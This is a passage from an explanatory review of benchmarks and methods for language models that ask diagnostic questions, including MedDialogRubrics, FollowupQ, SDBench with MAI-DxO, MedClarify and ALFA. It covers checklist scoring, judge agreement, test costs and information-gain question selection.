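3. A further model revised any set that failed, and the revised set went through the same checks.
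4. Three experts voted separately to keep or delete each point. Points with at least two votes stayed, and the team merged duplicates and used the experts' comments to improve the wording.

The resulting checklists contain more than 60,000 points, or about 12 per case. The points cover the main symptom, its urgency, competing diagnoses, medical history, lifestyle and the effect on daily life. Unlike the slots in MedRoundsQA, they are weighted by importance.

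Four doctor models interviewed the patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, meeting about 52% of the checklist by turn 9 or 10 and then leveling off. GPT-5 had met less than 30% at turn 4, but overtook DeepSeek-R1 by turn 9 and was still improving at the end. DeepSeek-R1 leveled off near 40%, and Qwen3-235B stayed at about 30% to 35% however long the interview lasted.

Gong and colleagues conclude that even advanced models miss nearly half of what experts consider essential. That is a harsh reading, because the stated limit was 12 turns, and a doctor model that asked about one thing at a time would need almost every question to match a different checklist point. No physicians took the test, so it is unclear what a good score would be. The differences between the four models are still informative, because all of them had the same number of turns and were told which aspects of the interview would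 count.

The reported results cover only history-taking, so they cannot show whether models that meet more of the checklist diagnose more patients correctly.

### FollowupQ: matching the questions that clinicians asked

A checklist can also come from questions that clinicians actually sent to patients. *Follow-up Question Generation For Enhanced Patient-Provider Conversations* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ACL conference, studied messages that patients send to their doctors online. A patient may take hours to reply, so it helps if the doctor asks everything at once.

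In one of their examples, a 55-year-old man having chemotherapy writes that he has felt "off" for several days and is losing his hair. The clinician asks what he means by "off" and whether he has had a fever, headaches or diarrhea. That makes four separate questions. The paper's measure, Requested Information Match (RIM), is the share of the clinician's questions that the system also asked:

RIM = |*Q* ∩ *Q̂*| / |*Q*|

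Here *Q* is the clinician's set of questions and *Q̂* is the system's. A system that asks about fever, headaches and diarrhea but not what "off" means scores 0.75, because it asked three of the clinician's four questions. Two questions match if they would get the same information, even if they are worded differently. Extra questions don't lower the score.

The system, FollowupQ, divides the work among several prompts to a language model. Some tell the model to look for relevant facts in the patient's medical record and medication list, and others tell it to ask about unclear symptoms, timing and self-treatment. The most productive prompts tell it to consider the worst diagnoses that could explain the message and write questions to rule them out. The table shows results on 150 real messages, for which clinicians had asked an average of 3.4 questions per message.

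| Llama-3-8B, from Gatto and colleagues | Questions per message | RIM | All the clinician's questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no set number | 11 | 0.35 | Not reported |
| Plain prompt, told to write 40 | 30 | 0.40 | 15% |
| FollowupQ | 36 | 0.62 | 34% |
| FollowupQ, duplicates removed | 22 | 0.57 | Not reported |
| FollowupQ, ten questions selected | 10 | 0.42 | Not reported |

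FollowupQ's advantage does not come only from asking more questions, since a plain prompt with examples produced 35 questions per message and scored 0.37. But the lead is much smaller when the list is short enough that a sick person might be willing to answer it. With ten questions, FollowupQ scored 7 points more than the plain prompt did with eleven.

The paper claims that FollowupQ reduces the follow-up messages clinicians need to send by 34%. This is the share of messages in the last column, about 51 of the 150, for which the system asked everything the clinician had asked. The researchers did not send FollowupQ's questions to patients or count later messages. In those cases, the clinician would be saved a message only if the patient answered about 36 questions, many of them duplicates, and none of the answers prompted a new question. The 34% is better read as the most that could be saved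 under good conditions.

### Thoroughness or judgment

Gatto and colleagues chose not to penalize extra questions because the clinicians they worked with said additional information helps. A busy clinician may also forget something useful. The choice is reasonable if answering takes the patient little effort, but it means RIM cannot distinguish a well-chosen list from a very long one. MedDialogRubrics has a similar weakness, but it is less severe because a pointless question uses up a turn.

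HealthBench's scores for physicians suggest that checklists do favor thoroughness. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13%, according to Inspect Evals, while GPT-3.5 scored 16%, though not necessarily on the same conversations. The physicians probably scored lower because they left out many things on the checklist, rather than because they knew less medicine, since 39% of HealthBench's items concern completeness.

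A checklist can also reward a model for holding back unnecessary questions, if it has an item for that. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a doctor reports that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis has falling oxygen levels. One item awards five points for not asking for unnecessary context, and another requires an early referral to emergency care. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would build this into every case by separating essential questions from useful ones. Useful questions could not make up for a missing essential one, and the top grade would require avoiding unnecessary questions.

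The wording of an item also affects scores. Some HealthBench Professional items give full points for meeting "at least one of the following". In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split such items into separate ones, each worth a share of the points, and regraded the same replies. Scores on the affected conversations fell by about 8 to 16 points. Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing separate items but acknowledge that the physician may have intended "at least one". This would often be true of items that list questions to ask, because one good question can make the others unnecessary.

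### Good questions that nobody listed

A model gets no credit for a useful question that the checklist's writers did not think of. In MedDialogRubrics, the experts voted on suggestions from language models, so a question that no model suggested was unlikely to be included. In FollowupQ, the list depends on how much time the clinician had. Clinicians averaged 3.4 questions per message during normal work, but a team writing questions for the study averaged 9.3 across 250 partly synthetic cases.

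Dixit and Hosseini tried to measure how common such gaps are. Most of their five LLM judges agreed that 89% of HealthBench Professional's checklists lacked an item that the conversation called for. But the judges agreed only slightly better than chance about which items or checklists had which flaws, so the percentage is very uncertain. The missing items could also concern any part of a good reply, not only its questions.

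One way to avoid the problem is to use general criteria instead of a list for each case. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 102 criteria to every conversation between a simulated patient and an AI agent that can book appointments or renew prescriptions. Any sensible question that assesses urgency, for example, can earn credit. The pass rate on urgency ranged from 32% of conversations for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest, and the agents often acted on a request without first checking the patient's symptoms. However, general criteria leave more to the judge, as does the question win-rate used with ALFA, which needs no checklist.

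### How well judges agree with physicians

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets an item. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate was highest for context-seeking, at 30.0%. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they grade, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

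Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was unclear, but in only 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain, close to the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Checklist verdicts are therefore least reliable in conversations where asking a question is most important.

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1 was 0.71, and the physicians' ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. Macro F1 averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts, and 1 is perfect. It is more informative than plain agreement because physicians marked 77% of items as met. A judge that always chose "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of about 0.43.

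HealthBench describes disagreement as "inherent in the exercise" and attributes it partly to differences in specialty, risk tolerance and communication style. That is a fair defense of the judge, but it does not make individual verdicts reliable. Averaging over thousands of items removes random errors, but not a bias that physicians and judges share, such as a preference for longer replies.

Changing the judge can change the scores a lot. When Inspect Evals replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o mini as the judge on 250 conversations from HealthBench Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% instead of the 2% OpenAI had reported. Rankings are more stable. Flathers and colleagues graded 20 models with three judges from different companies, and the judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, although the most lenient gave scores about 12 points higher than the strictest. After the team corrected for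 strictness, the judges showed no clear preference for their own companies' models.

That last result is somewhat reassuring about MedDialogRubrics, whose main scores come from a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the doctor models tested. Gong and colleagues compared the vote with expert verdicts on 300 cases and found F1 scores of 75% to 79%. Random errors at that level would mostly pull the models' scores closer together, so they are unlikely to have created Gemini's lead.

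In FollowupQ, by contrast, the judge's errors can inflate the score. The judge compares each of the clinician's questions with every question the system wrote, and it had a macro F1 of 0.87 on 100 pairs labeled by one family physician. If it wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, and these errors were independent, a clinician's question that the system never asked would have about a 30% chance of counting as covered when the system's list had 36 questions. Lists of similar length benefit equally, so this does not explain FollowupQ's lead over a plain prompt with 35 questions, but it could explain part of the advantage of long lists over short ones.

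All these checks use clinicians' opinions as the standard. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of people using AI to understand their own health questions, points out that someone who grades a conversation afterwards may prefer different replies from the person who needed the answer.

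## SDBench: asking questions and ordering tests at a cost

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, adds up the cost of the questions and tests a model uses to reach a diagnosis. MediQ, by contrast, treats a blood count as one more question to the patient, and most checklists don't limit how much a model can ask. A Microsoft team introduced SDBench in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), together with MAI-DxO, a method that has a language model weigh what a question or test could reveal against its price.

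### Journal cases opened step by step

SDBench contains 304 cases that appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses them because they are difficult and instructive, and each runs to several pages. The doctor model starts with two or three sentences, like these from a June 2025 case, reworded here:

> A 63-year-old woman is short of breath and swollen with fluid. Her soft tissue has thickened at the back of the abdomen, in the middle of the chest, and around the heart and blood vessels.

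The model is given no answer options. At each step, it can ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or give a diagnosis, which ends the case. It has to name tests precisely, so "complete blood count" is acceptable but "blood work" is not.

A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as the gatekeeper and answers these requests. It works like a patient simulator that also reports test results. It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis. It follows rules that physicians designed, revealing only what the question or test would reveal in a clinic and never interpreting a result. Its replies are in clinical language, like most of MediQ's.

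A third model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, which allows a minor omission if the patient's care would stay largely the same. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five. In four of those, they thought the judge had been too strict.

### When the published case has no answer

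In early trials, the doctor model often asked for facts that the published case did not contain. The gatekeeper originally replied "Not Available", which suggested that the model was on the wrong track, because a published case mostly covers what proved relevant to the patient. The reply also discouraged sensible lines of questioning that the patient's own doctors had not followed.

Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fit the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 replies, some real and some invented. They flagged eight as possible problems but agreed that none revealed the diagnosis.

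This avoids MediQ's fixed refusals, but it also means that some of the evidence comes from a model that already knows the answer.

### The price of a question

A physician visit costs $300 and covers the physical examination and any number of consecutive questions. Ordering a test ends the visit. Asking ten questions before a blood test therefore costs the same as asking one, which rewards a model for taking a thorough history first.

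To price each test, a language model translates the request into a standard billing code, and the program looks up that code in a large US health system's 2023 price list. This worked for over 98% of tests, and a language model estimated the prices of the rest.

Nori and colleagues use money as a rough stand-in for the other reasons doctors hesitate to order a test, such as pain, risk and delay. This works for laparoscopy, which would be expensive in SDBench but counted as an ordinary question in ClinGuide-MT. It works less well for cheap but unpleasant tests.

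### Five roles for one model

MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. It leaves the model unchanged, unlike reinforcement learning with question costs, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) studied. The panel discusses the case, then agrees whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. In the standard version, it can ask up to five questions or order up to three tests at a time.

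The panel asked 15 questions about the 63-year-old woman before it ordered any tests. One reply listed desmopressin, a drug that reduces urine production, among her medications, so the panel asked why she was taking it. The table shows how the roles worked when the panel chose its first tests.

| Role | Task | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates it after each finding | IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder), then Erdheim–Chester disease (a rare build-up of certain white blood cells), then lymphoma |
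| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks the tests that best separate those diagnoses | The level of the antibody IgG4 in the blood, plus routine blood tests |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis | Bone involvement could point to Erdheim–Chester disease instead |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper alternatives and rejects expensive tests that would reveal little | Approves, since all the tests are cheap |
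| Dr. Checklist | Silently checks test names and consistency | No visible comment |

The IgG4 level was normal, so Erdheim–Chester disease became the leading diagnosis. The panel then ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test, and wrote down in advance which biopsy result would prove that diagnosis.

Another case shows more clearly how the roles change what the model asks. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. With a short, plain prompt, OpenAI's o3 suspected that an antibiotic was poisoning the patient. It ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. When o3 ran under MAI-DxO, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility in the first round that the patient had been exposed to a poison in the hospital, and the panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking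 it, and a targeted blood test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795.

The question cost little, but the model had to suspect poisoning before it could ask it. Rao and colleagues worried that models settle on one answer too early, and in this case listing alternatives early led the model to the key question.

### One comparison of accuracy and cost

For the 2025 results, every AI system worked through all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only the 56 most recent.

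| Results from Nori and colleagues | Correct diagnoses (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

With a limited budget, MAI-DxO diagnosed slightly more cases than o3 alone and saved $5,454 per patient, or about 69%. But the plain prompt used for o3 alone never mentioned cost, and it told the model to make sure it asked enough questions and ordered enough tests. Adding one sentence about avoiding unnecessary tests might have achieved some of that saving without a panel of doctors.

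Higher accuracy quickly becomes expensive. For 100 patients, the limited-budget version costs $239,600 and gets about 79.9 diagnoses right. Combining several panels costs $718,400 and gets 85.5 right. Each additional correct diagnosis therefore costs

($718,400 − $239,600) / (85.5 − 79.9) = $478,800 / 5.6 ≈ $85,500

That cost could be reasonable for a curable cancer but hard to justify for a condition with no treatment.

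Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), led with the accuracy of the most expensive version, "up to 85%", and called it more than four times the physicians' rate. The paper's claim that MAI-DxO costs 20% less than physicians matches the cheaper version's results. Both comparisons use MAI-DxO's results on 304 cases but physicians' results on only 56.

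The paper's appendix gives a fairer comparison, on the same 56 cases. With no budget limit, MAI-DxO diagnosed 47 of them correctly (83.9%). It cost $3,991 per case when it made one request at a time, as the physicians did. It spent about $1,000 more per case than the physicians and made roughly four times as many correct diagnoses.

When the system could batch its requests, accuracy was the same but the cost rose to $5,084, probably because a model that sees each result before choosing the next test can skip some tests. In a clinic, the extra waiting and needle pricks from ordering tests one at a time might cancel out that saving.

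### The physicians' working conditions

The 21 physicians in the 2025 study practiced in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. They typed questions to the same gatekeeper, with no limit on time or tests. They averaged 6.6 questions, 7.2 tests and just under 12 minutes per case. The best physician diagnosed 41% of cases correctly.

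The doctors in the study could not use search engines, AI systems or other online medical sources. Nori and colleagues banned these because the original cases are online. In practice, few doctors would try to diagnose such a rare disease without looking anything up, and doctors would refer many of these patients to a specialist.

The follow-up study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, addresses the first of these objections. On the 304 hard cases, MAI-DxO got 83% right, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Physicians without references got 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The ban on textbooks and online sources had therefore lowered the physicians' scores, but it accounts for only 14 points of the 61-point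 gap.

The objection about specialists remains, because the new study also compared the system with generalists working alone. One doctor may never have seen a disease that a hospital team would recognize at once. Nori and colleagues themselves asked in 2025 whether such a system should be compared with a single physician or a whole hospital's staff. For a patient in a remote clinic with one generalist, the study's comparison is the relevant one.

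### More ordinary patients

The journal cases exclude healthy people and those with harmless complaints, so the 2025 study could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses such people with a disease they don't have. A system that suspects Erdheim–Chester disease in every patient with swelling could do well on these cases and cause many needless biopsies in other patients.

The 2026 study added a set of more typical emergency department cases. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of them correctly and physicians 47%, so its advantage is not limited to unusual cases. Its lead fell from 47 percentage points to 33, mainly because the physicians did better. Both scores count correct diagnoses, so they do not measure how well the system would recognize that a patient needs no further tests.

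Models might also have seen the older cases in training. Most of the 56 recent cases came out after the training data ended for the models tested in 2025, and MAI-DxO did about as well on those 56 as on the rest. This check is weaker for models released in 2026, because their training data could include all 304 cases.

### Evidence from a model that knows the answer

The paper's transcript of the 63-year-old woman's case marks which of the gatekeeper's replies were real and which were invented. The gatekeeper invented nine of its answers to the panel's first 15 questions. It also invented the biopsy, the leg X-rays and the normal IgG4 level that changed the leading diagnosis. The biopsy showed the pattern that the panel had said would prove Erdheim–Chester disease, and the X-rays showed the bone changes the panel expected.

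Those results are plausible if the woman has the disease, so they aren't the kind of leak the reviewing physicians checked for. But real biopsies sometimes miss the diseased tissue, and real scans can be ambiguous. A gatekeeper that writes each result to fit a known diagnosis probably makes tests more decisive than they are in a hospital. Physicians could get the same help, but only if they thought of the right test, so the effect may favor whoever already suspects the right disease.

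A study with real patients would remove this problem. Microsoft plans one with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will receive their usual care and also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its assessments with the physicians'. For now, the costs are also estimates from a simulation, as EconoTimes notes, and no hospital has yet achieved the savings.

### Asking well and knowing medicine

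The gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians is weak evidence about the skill of asking questions, because the two also differ in medical knowledge. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) emphasizes the step-by-step method, but a model can use that method on a rare disease only if it has learned about the disease. Comparing the same model with and without the panel gives better evidence, since its medical knowledge stays the same.

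A Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), gives several of these comparisons from the *Science* study.

| Correct diagnoses (%), from Сизов | Plain prompt | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | Almost 69 |
| Hard cases, GPT-5 | 78.9 | About 83 |
| Hard cases, GPT-5.5 | 72 | Almost 87 |
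| Emergency cases, GPT-5.5 | About 85 | About 85 |

GPT-5.5 gained about 15 points on the hard cases, at a slightly lower cost. It must already have had enough medical knowledge to diagnose those patients, but with the plain prompt it didn't request the right evidence or didn't use it. GPT-5 gained only about 4 points, though its cost fell by about $3,000 from $8,400. SDBench's prices are for visits and tests, although Сизов describes these sums as the cost of running the AI. Running o3 cost only about 15 cents per case in 2025.

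The panel could not fully make up for a weaker model, as Gemini 2.5 Flash with the whole panel still scored lower than GPT-5 with a plain prompt. On the emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5, so their lead over physicians there came from the models themselves. A plain prompt may be enough when the likely diseases are familiar and the obvious tests determine the diagnosis.

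Even the 15-point gain is not due only to better asking, because the panel also changes how the model interprets what it finds. Dr. Challenger might correct a diagnosis by rereading an old result without requesting a new one. Giving the plain model the panel's finished transcripts, as Ravenda and colleagues did with interviews in *Hx2Dx*, would separate the two effects. The bills are more direct evidence of what the models requested. In 2025, o3 reached almost the same accuracy with the limited-budget panel as without it, for less than a third of the money. Counting only correct answers would not have shown that difference.

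## MedClarify: choosing the next question by expected information

In MAI-DxO, the language model judges which test would best separate the leading diagnoses. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of that judgment with a calculation. Its doctor model writes several possible questions, estimates how much uncertainty each would remove, and asks the one with the highest estimate. The method uses existing language models without further training.

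### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all of them are equally likely. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of diagnosis *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Four equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one.

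Suppose a question splits the four diagnoses two and two. Either reply leaves two equally likely diagnoses, or 1 bit, so the question gains 1 bit. Another question splits them one and three. There is a 1/4 chance that the reply settles the case and leaves 0 bits, and a 3/4 chance that it leaves three diagnoses, or about 1.58 bits. On average, the question gains

2 − (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58) ≈ 0.81 bits

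This average is the expected information gain, which Lindley first proposed in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). For a question *q* with possible replies *r*, it is

gain(*q*) = *H*(before) − Σ *P*(*r*) × *H*(after *r*)

In medicine, a reply usually makes some diagnoses more likely and others less likely without ruling any out. The formula works the same way with the new probabilities.

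### From a list of diagnoses to a question

One of the paper's examples is a 50-year-old man who has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. He has acute pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas. MedClarify chooses each question in three steps and then updates its list:

1. The language model lists five specific diagnoses and gives each a confidence score between 0.1 and 1.
2. It writes four questions, each meant to count against the top diagnosis and support one of the other four. A fifth question looks for diseases that are not on the list.
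3. For each question, the model writes two new lists of diagnoses, one for a reply that supports the targeted disease and one for a reply that counts against it. A program scores the questions from these lists, and MedClarify asks the best one.
4. After the patient's reply, the program updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, which combines the earlier probabilities with how well each disease explains the new evidence.

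The interview ends after ten questions, or earlier if the top diagnosis passes 97% or leads the next one by more than 85 percentage points.

MedClarify asked this man whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had drunk alcohol, and it diagnosed pancreatitis. A simpler system, which did not score its questions, asked mostly about his heart, lungs and circulation. It diagnosed acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart.

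The language model supplies all the medical judgment, including the diagnoses, the confidence scores, the questions and the imagined results of each reply. The program does the arithmetic. Choosing one question takes about 16 calls to the language model: one for the list, five for the questions and ten for the imagined replies.

### What the score rewards

Information gain has a weight of 0.5 in the score. A second term, with a weight of 0.35, favors questions whose two possible replies lead to very different kinds of disease. To measure this, the program compares the diagnoses' chapters in the International Classification of Diseases. Two diseases in the same chapter count as fully alike, while an infection and a hormonal disorder have a similarity of 0.20. A language model estimated these similarities too.

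The last term, weighted 0.15, favors questions that leave the confidence scores evenly spread, so that the system keeps considering rarer conditions. This works against information gain, which favors questions that concentrate the probability on a few diagnoses.

MedClarify's information gain also differs from the standard formula, because it gives both replies a weight of ½, however likely each one is. In the earlier example, the question that splits the diagnoses one and three would score

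2 − (½ × 0 + ½ × 1.58) ≈ 1.21 bits

That is more than the 1 bit for the even split, although the question yields only 0.81 bits on average. The shortcut therefore overrates questions for which an unlikely "yes" would settle the case. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) avoid fixed weights by estimating the gain from the language model's predicted probabilities. They tested their method on Twenty Questions and on inferring users' preferences.

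### How much of the gain comes from choosing well

Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases: 170 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, 129 from MediQ and 170 from MedQA. Llama-3.3-70B was the main language model. The doctor model started with only the patient's demographics and main symptom, and had to name the disease without seeing answer options. A patient simulator had the full case and could reveal one fact per question, including laboratory and imaging results.

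| Correct diagnoses (%), from Wong and colleagues | Image Challenge | MediQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening facts only, no questions | 8.7 | 26.0 | 15.2 |
| Plain questioning | 28.0 | 41.2 | 44.3 |
| MedClarify | 36.1 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
| Full record, no questions | 36.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 |

The paper's headline result is that MedClarify reduced diagnostic errors by about 27 percentage points compared with the first row, where the model could not ask questions. Plain questioning, in which the model writes one question at a time without scoring alternatives, already reduced errors by 21.2 points, and MedClarify reduced them by another 5.7.

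MedClarify led to 32% fewer errors than asking no questions and 9% fewer than plain questioning. The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 48%, but the results support the 32% given in its discussion.

MedClarify also updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule, which the plain version does not do, so even the 5.7 points do not come only from better questions. A third version uses information gain alone, without the other two terms or Bayes' rule. Wong and colleagues report that it did worse than MedClarify but give no scores.

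MedClarify's average accuracy was only about 2 points below that of the same model with the full record, so better questions could add little more here. Even with every fact, Llama diagnosed fewer than half of the cases. MedClarify's advantage over plain questioning was smaller with a stronger model. On the MediQ cases, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 50.4%, a difference of three patients.

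MedClarify asked an average of 8.96 questions per case, compared with 9.81 for plain questioning. The limit was ten, so most interviews must have run close to it, and the test therefore provides little evidence about whether MedClarify can stop at the right time.

### Information gain in other systems

Later studies have had different results on how well the rule works. *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a Bayesian network, which maps the links between diseases, symptoms and risk factors and gives each link a probability. A language model had built the network from a small set of patient cases and medical websites. In one version, the program always asked the question with the highest expected information gain. In another, the language model was given the network's probabilities but chose the question itself.

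| Top diagnosis correct on 882 DDXPlus cases (%), from Saley and colleagues | No network | Highest information gain | Model chooses, with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 4B | 21 | 30 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 37 | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37 | 38 | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 41 | 53 |

Choosing questions by information gain helped the weakest model most and made the strongest one in the table much worse. Saley and colleagues attribute the decline to the rule's considering only one question at a time. The network is another likely cause. Used alone, it ranked the right disease first in only 38% of cases, so Qwen3-32B was asking questions chosen by a network that diagnosed less accurately than it did. Larger models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, gained little or nothing from the network even when they chose the questions themselves.

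The rule did much better in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). On 490 DDXPlus cases, the paper's adaptation of BED-LLM diagnosed 87% correctly with about four questions, while a method that plans several replies ahead got about 65% right. BED-LLM's accuracy was identical with three language models, so the choice of model probably contributed very little to it.

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6, a recent frontier model, with a decision tree that always picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. GPT-5.6 asked more questions than the tree but got less information from each. It still did worse than the tree when given the evidence the tree had gathered. Huang and colleagues likewise found that models asking similarly informative questions can differ widely in accuracy.

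Other researchers reward models during training for the information their questions gain, whereas all the methods compared here choose questions without such training.

### When the probabilities are wrong

An estimate of information gain is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested GPT-6 Sol on four medical question sets and found that its average stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points. On exam questions, its stated confidence averaged 97.3%, but only 82.7% of its answers were correct.

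Suppose a doctor model gives its top diagnosis a probability of 97% and divides the rest equally among three others. The entropy is then about 0.24 bits. If the correct probability for the top diagnosis is 83%, the entropy is about 0.93 bits. The model would underestimate the remaining uncertainty almost fourfold, which would leave little reason for it to ask another question.

Wong and colleagues argue that the confidence scores need only rank the diagnoses sensibly. But ranking isn't enough for the calculation, because the two sets of probabilities above have the same order and very different entropies. MedClarify did improve calibration, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 16 percentage points, compared with 37 for plain questioning. That gap is still large for a system that may stop at 97% confidence.

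Adjusting the probabilities using cases with known answers greatly reduced the overconfidence of Saley and colleagues' network. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures uncertainty by the size of a prediction set, a list of answers long enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. A long list means the model is still uncertain, even if its stated probabilities suggest otherwise.

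### Questions that help only in pairs

A method that chooses one question at a time can miss facts that are useful only together. Suppose a patient's rash comes either from a new drug or from a virus. Knowing only when the rash began, or only when the patient first took the drug, may not help distinguish the two causes. Each question then gains 0 bits, so the method would rank almost any other question higher. But knowing both dates would rule out the drug if the rash began before the first dose.

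A language model can sometimes avoid this problem by putting both facts into one question. In another of the paper's examples, MedClarify asked a woman whether her joint pain had started before or after she began taking ibuprofen. This works only if the model proposes the combined question, because the scoring step can only choose among proposed questions.

Planning ahead is the more general solution, but the system must predict several replies in a row, and errors in those predictions can accumulate. This may be one reason planning ahead did worse than BED-LLM in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

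### Why a question worth few bits may come first

Information gain treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a patient's chest pain has only three possible causes: acid reflux (49%), a strained muscle (49%) and a heart attack (2%). One question would reveal with certainty whether the cause is a strained muscle, and another whether it is a heart attack.

We assume that the doctor treats the most likely remaining diagnosis, that confusing reflux with a strained muscle causes 1 unit of harm, and that missing a heart attack causes *h* units.

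| Question | Expected information gain | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a strained muscle? | 1.00 bit | 0.49 × 1 = 0.49 |
| Is it a heart attack? | 0.14 bits | 0.02 × *h* |

The muscle question gains about seven times as much information as the heart attack question. But the heart attack question prevents more harm if missing a heart attack is more than 24.5 times as bad as confusing the two milder conditions (*h* > 24.5). At *h* = 1,000, the heart attack question prevents 20 units of harm and the muscle question prevents about half a unit.

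MedClarify's equal weights would raise the heart attack question to about 0.62 bits, still well below the muscle question. The system would also write a question to confirm a heart attack only if it were among the five diagnoses on the list. The relatedness term does not measure danger, since a heart attack and harmless extra heartbeats belong to the same chapter of the classification. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate whether the questions were safe or clinically appropriate.

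Zhou and colleagues' system accounts for harm when choosing a question. It estimates the expected loss from giving a diagnosis now. Half of that loss comes from a wrong main diagnosis and half from leaving plausible diseases off the list of alternatives, with severe diseases counting double. The system asks another question only if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the penalty for asking.

Replacing entropy with this loss in an otherwise identical system reduced the loss by 21.5%. The share of patients whose list left out a plausible severe disease fell from 39.0% to 29.9%, while accuracy on the main diagnosis stayed at about 96%. However, the lists averaged 15 of the 49 possible diseases, which would be long for a doctor to act on. The loss also counts severe diseases only double, well below the factor of about 25 at which the heart attack question becomes the better choice.

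## ALFA: training on what makes a question good

Unlike MedClarify, ALFA (ALignment via Fine-grained Attributes) trains the language model itself to write better questions. Several members of the MediQ team released it in February 2025, along with MediQ-AskDocs, a collection of patients' posts and follow-up questions from an online forum that provides both the training data and a new test.

ALFA is based on the view that "good" is too vague a target. People often disagree about which of two questions is better overall but may still agree that one is clearer. ALFA therefore splits quality into six attributes and trains on each.

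### Six attributes of a good question

One of the posts in the ALFA paper, shortened and reworded, runs like this:

> My husband is 24. He wakes up with the bed soaked in sweat, and he sweats all day too. He has always been like this, even before he took up bodybuilding. He takes sertraline for his mood and lisdexamfetamine for ADHD. What could be causing it?

The questions below are invented to illustrate each attribute.

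| Attribute | Better question | Worse question |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity: the reader can tell what the question means | On how many nights in the past week did he soak the sheets? | Has it been bad lately? |
| Focus: it sticks to one matter | Has he lost weight without trying? | Has he lost weight, what does he eat, how does he sleep, and is his family healthy? |
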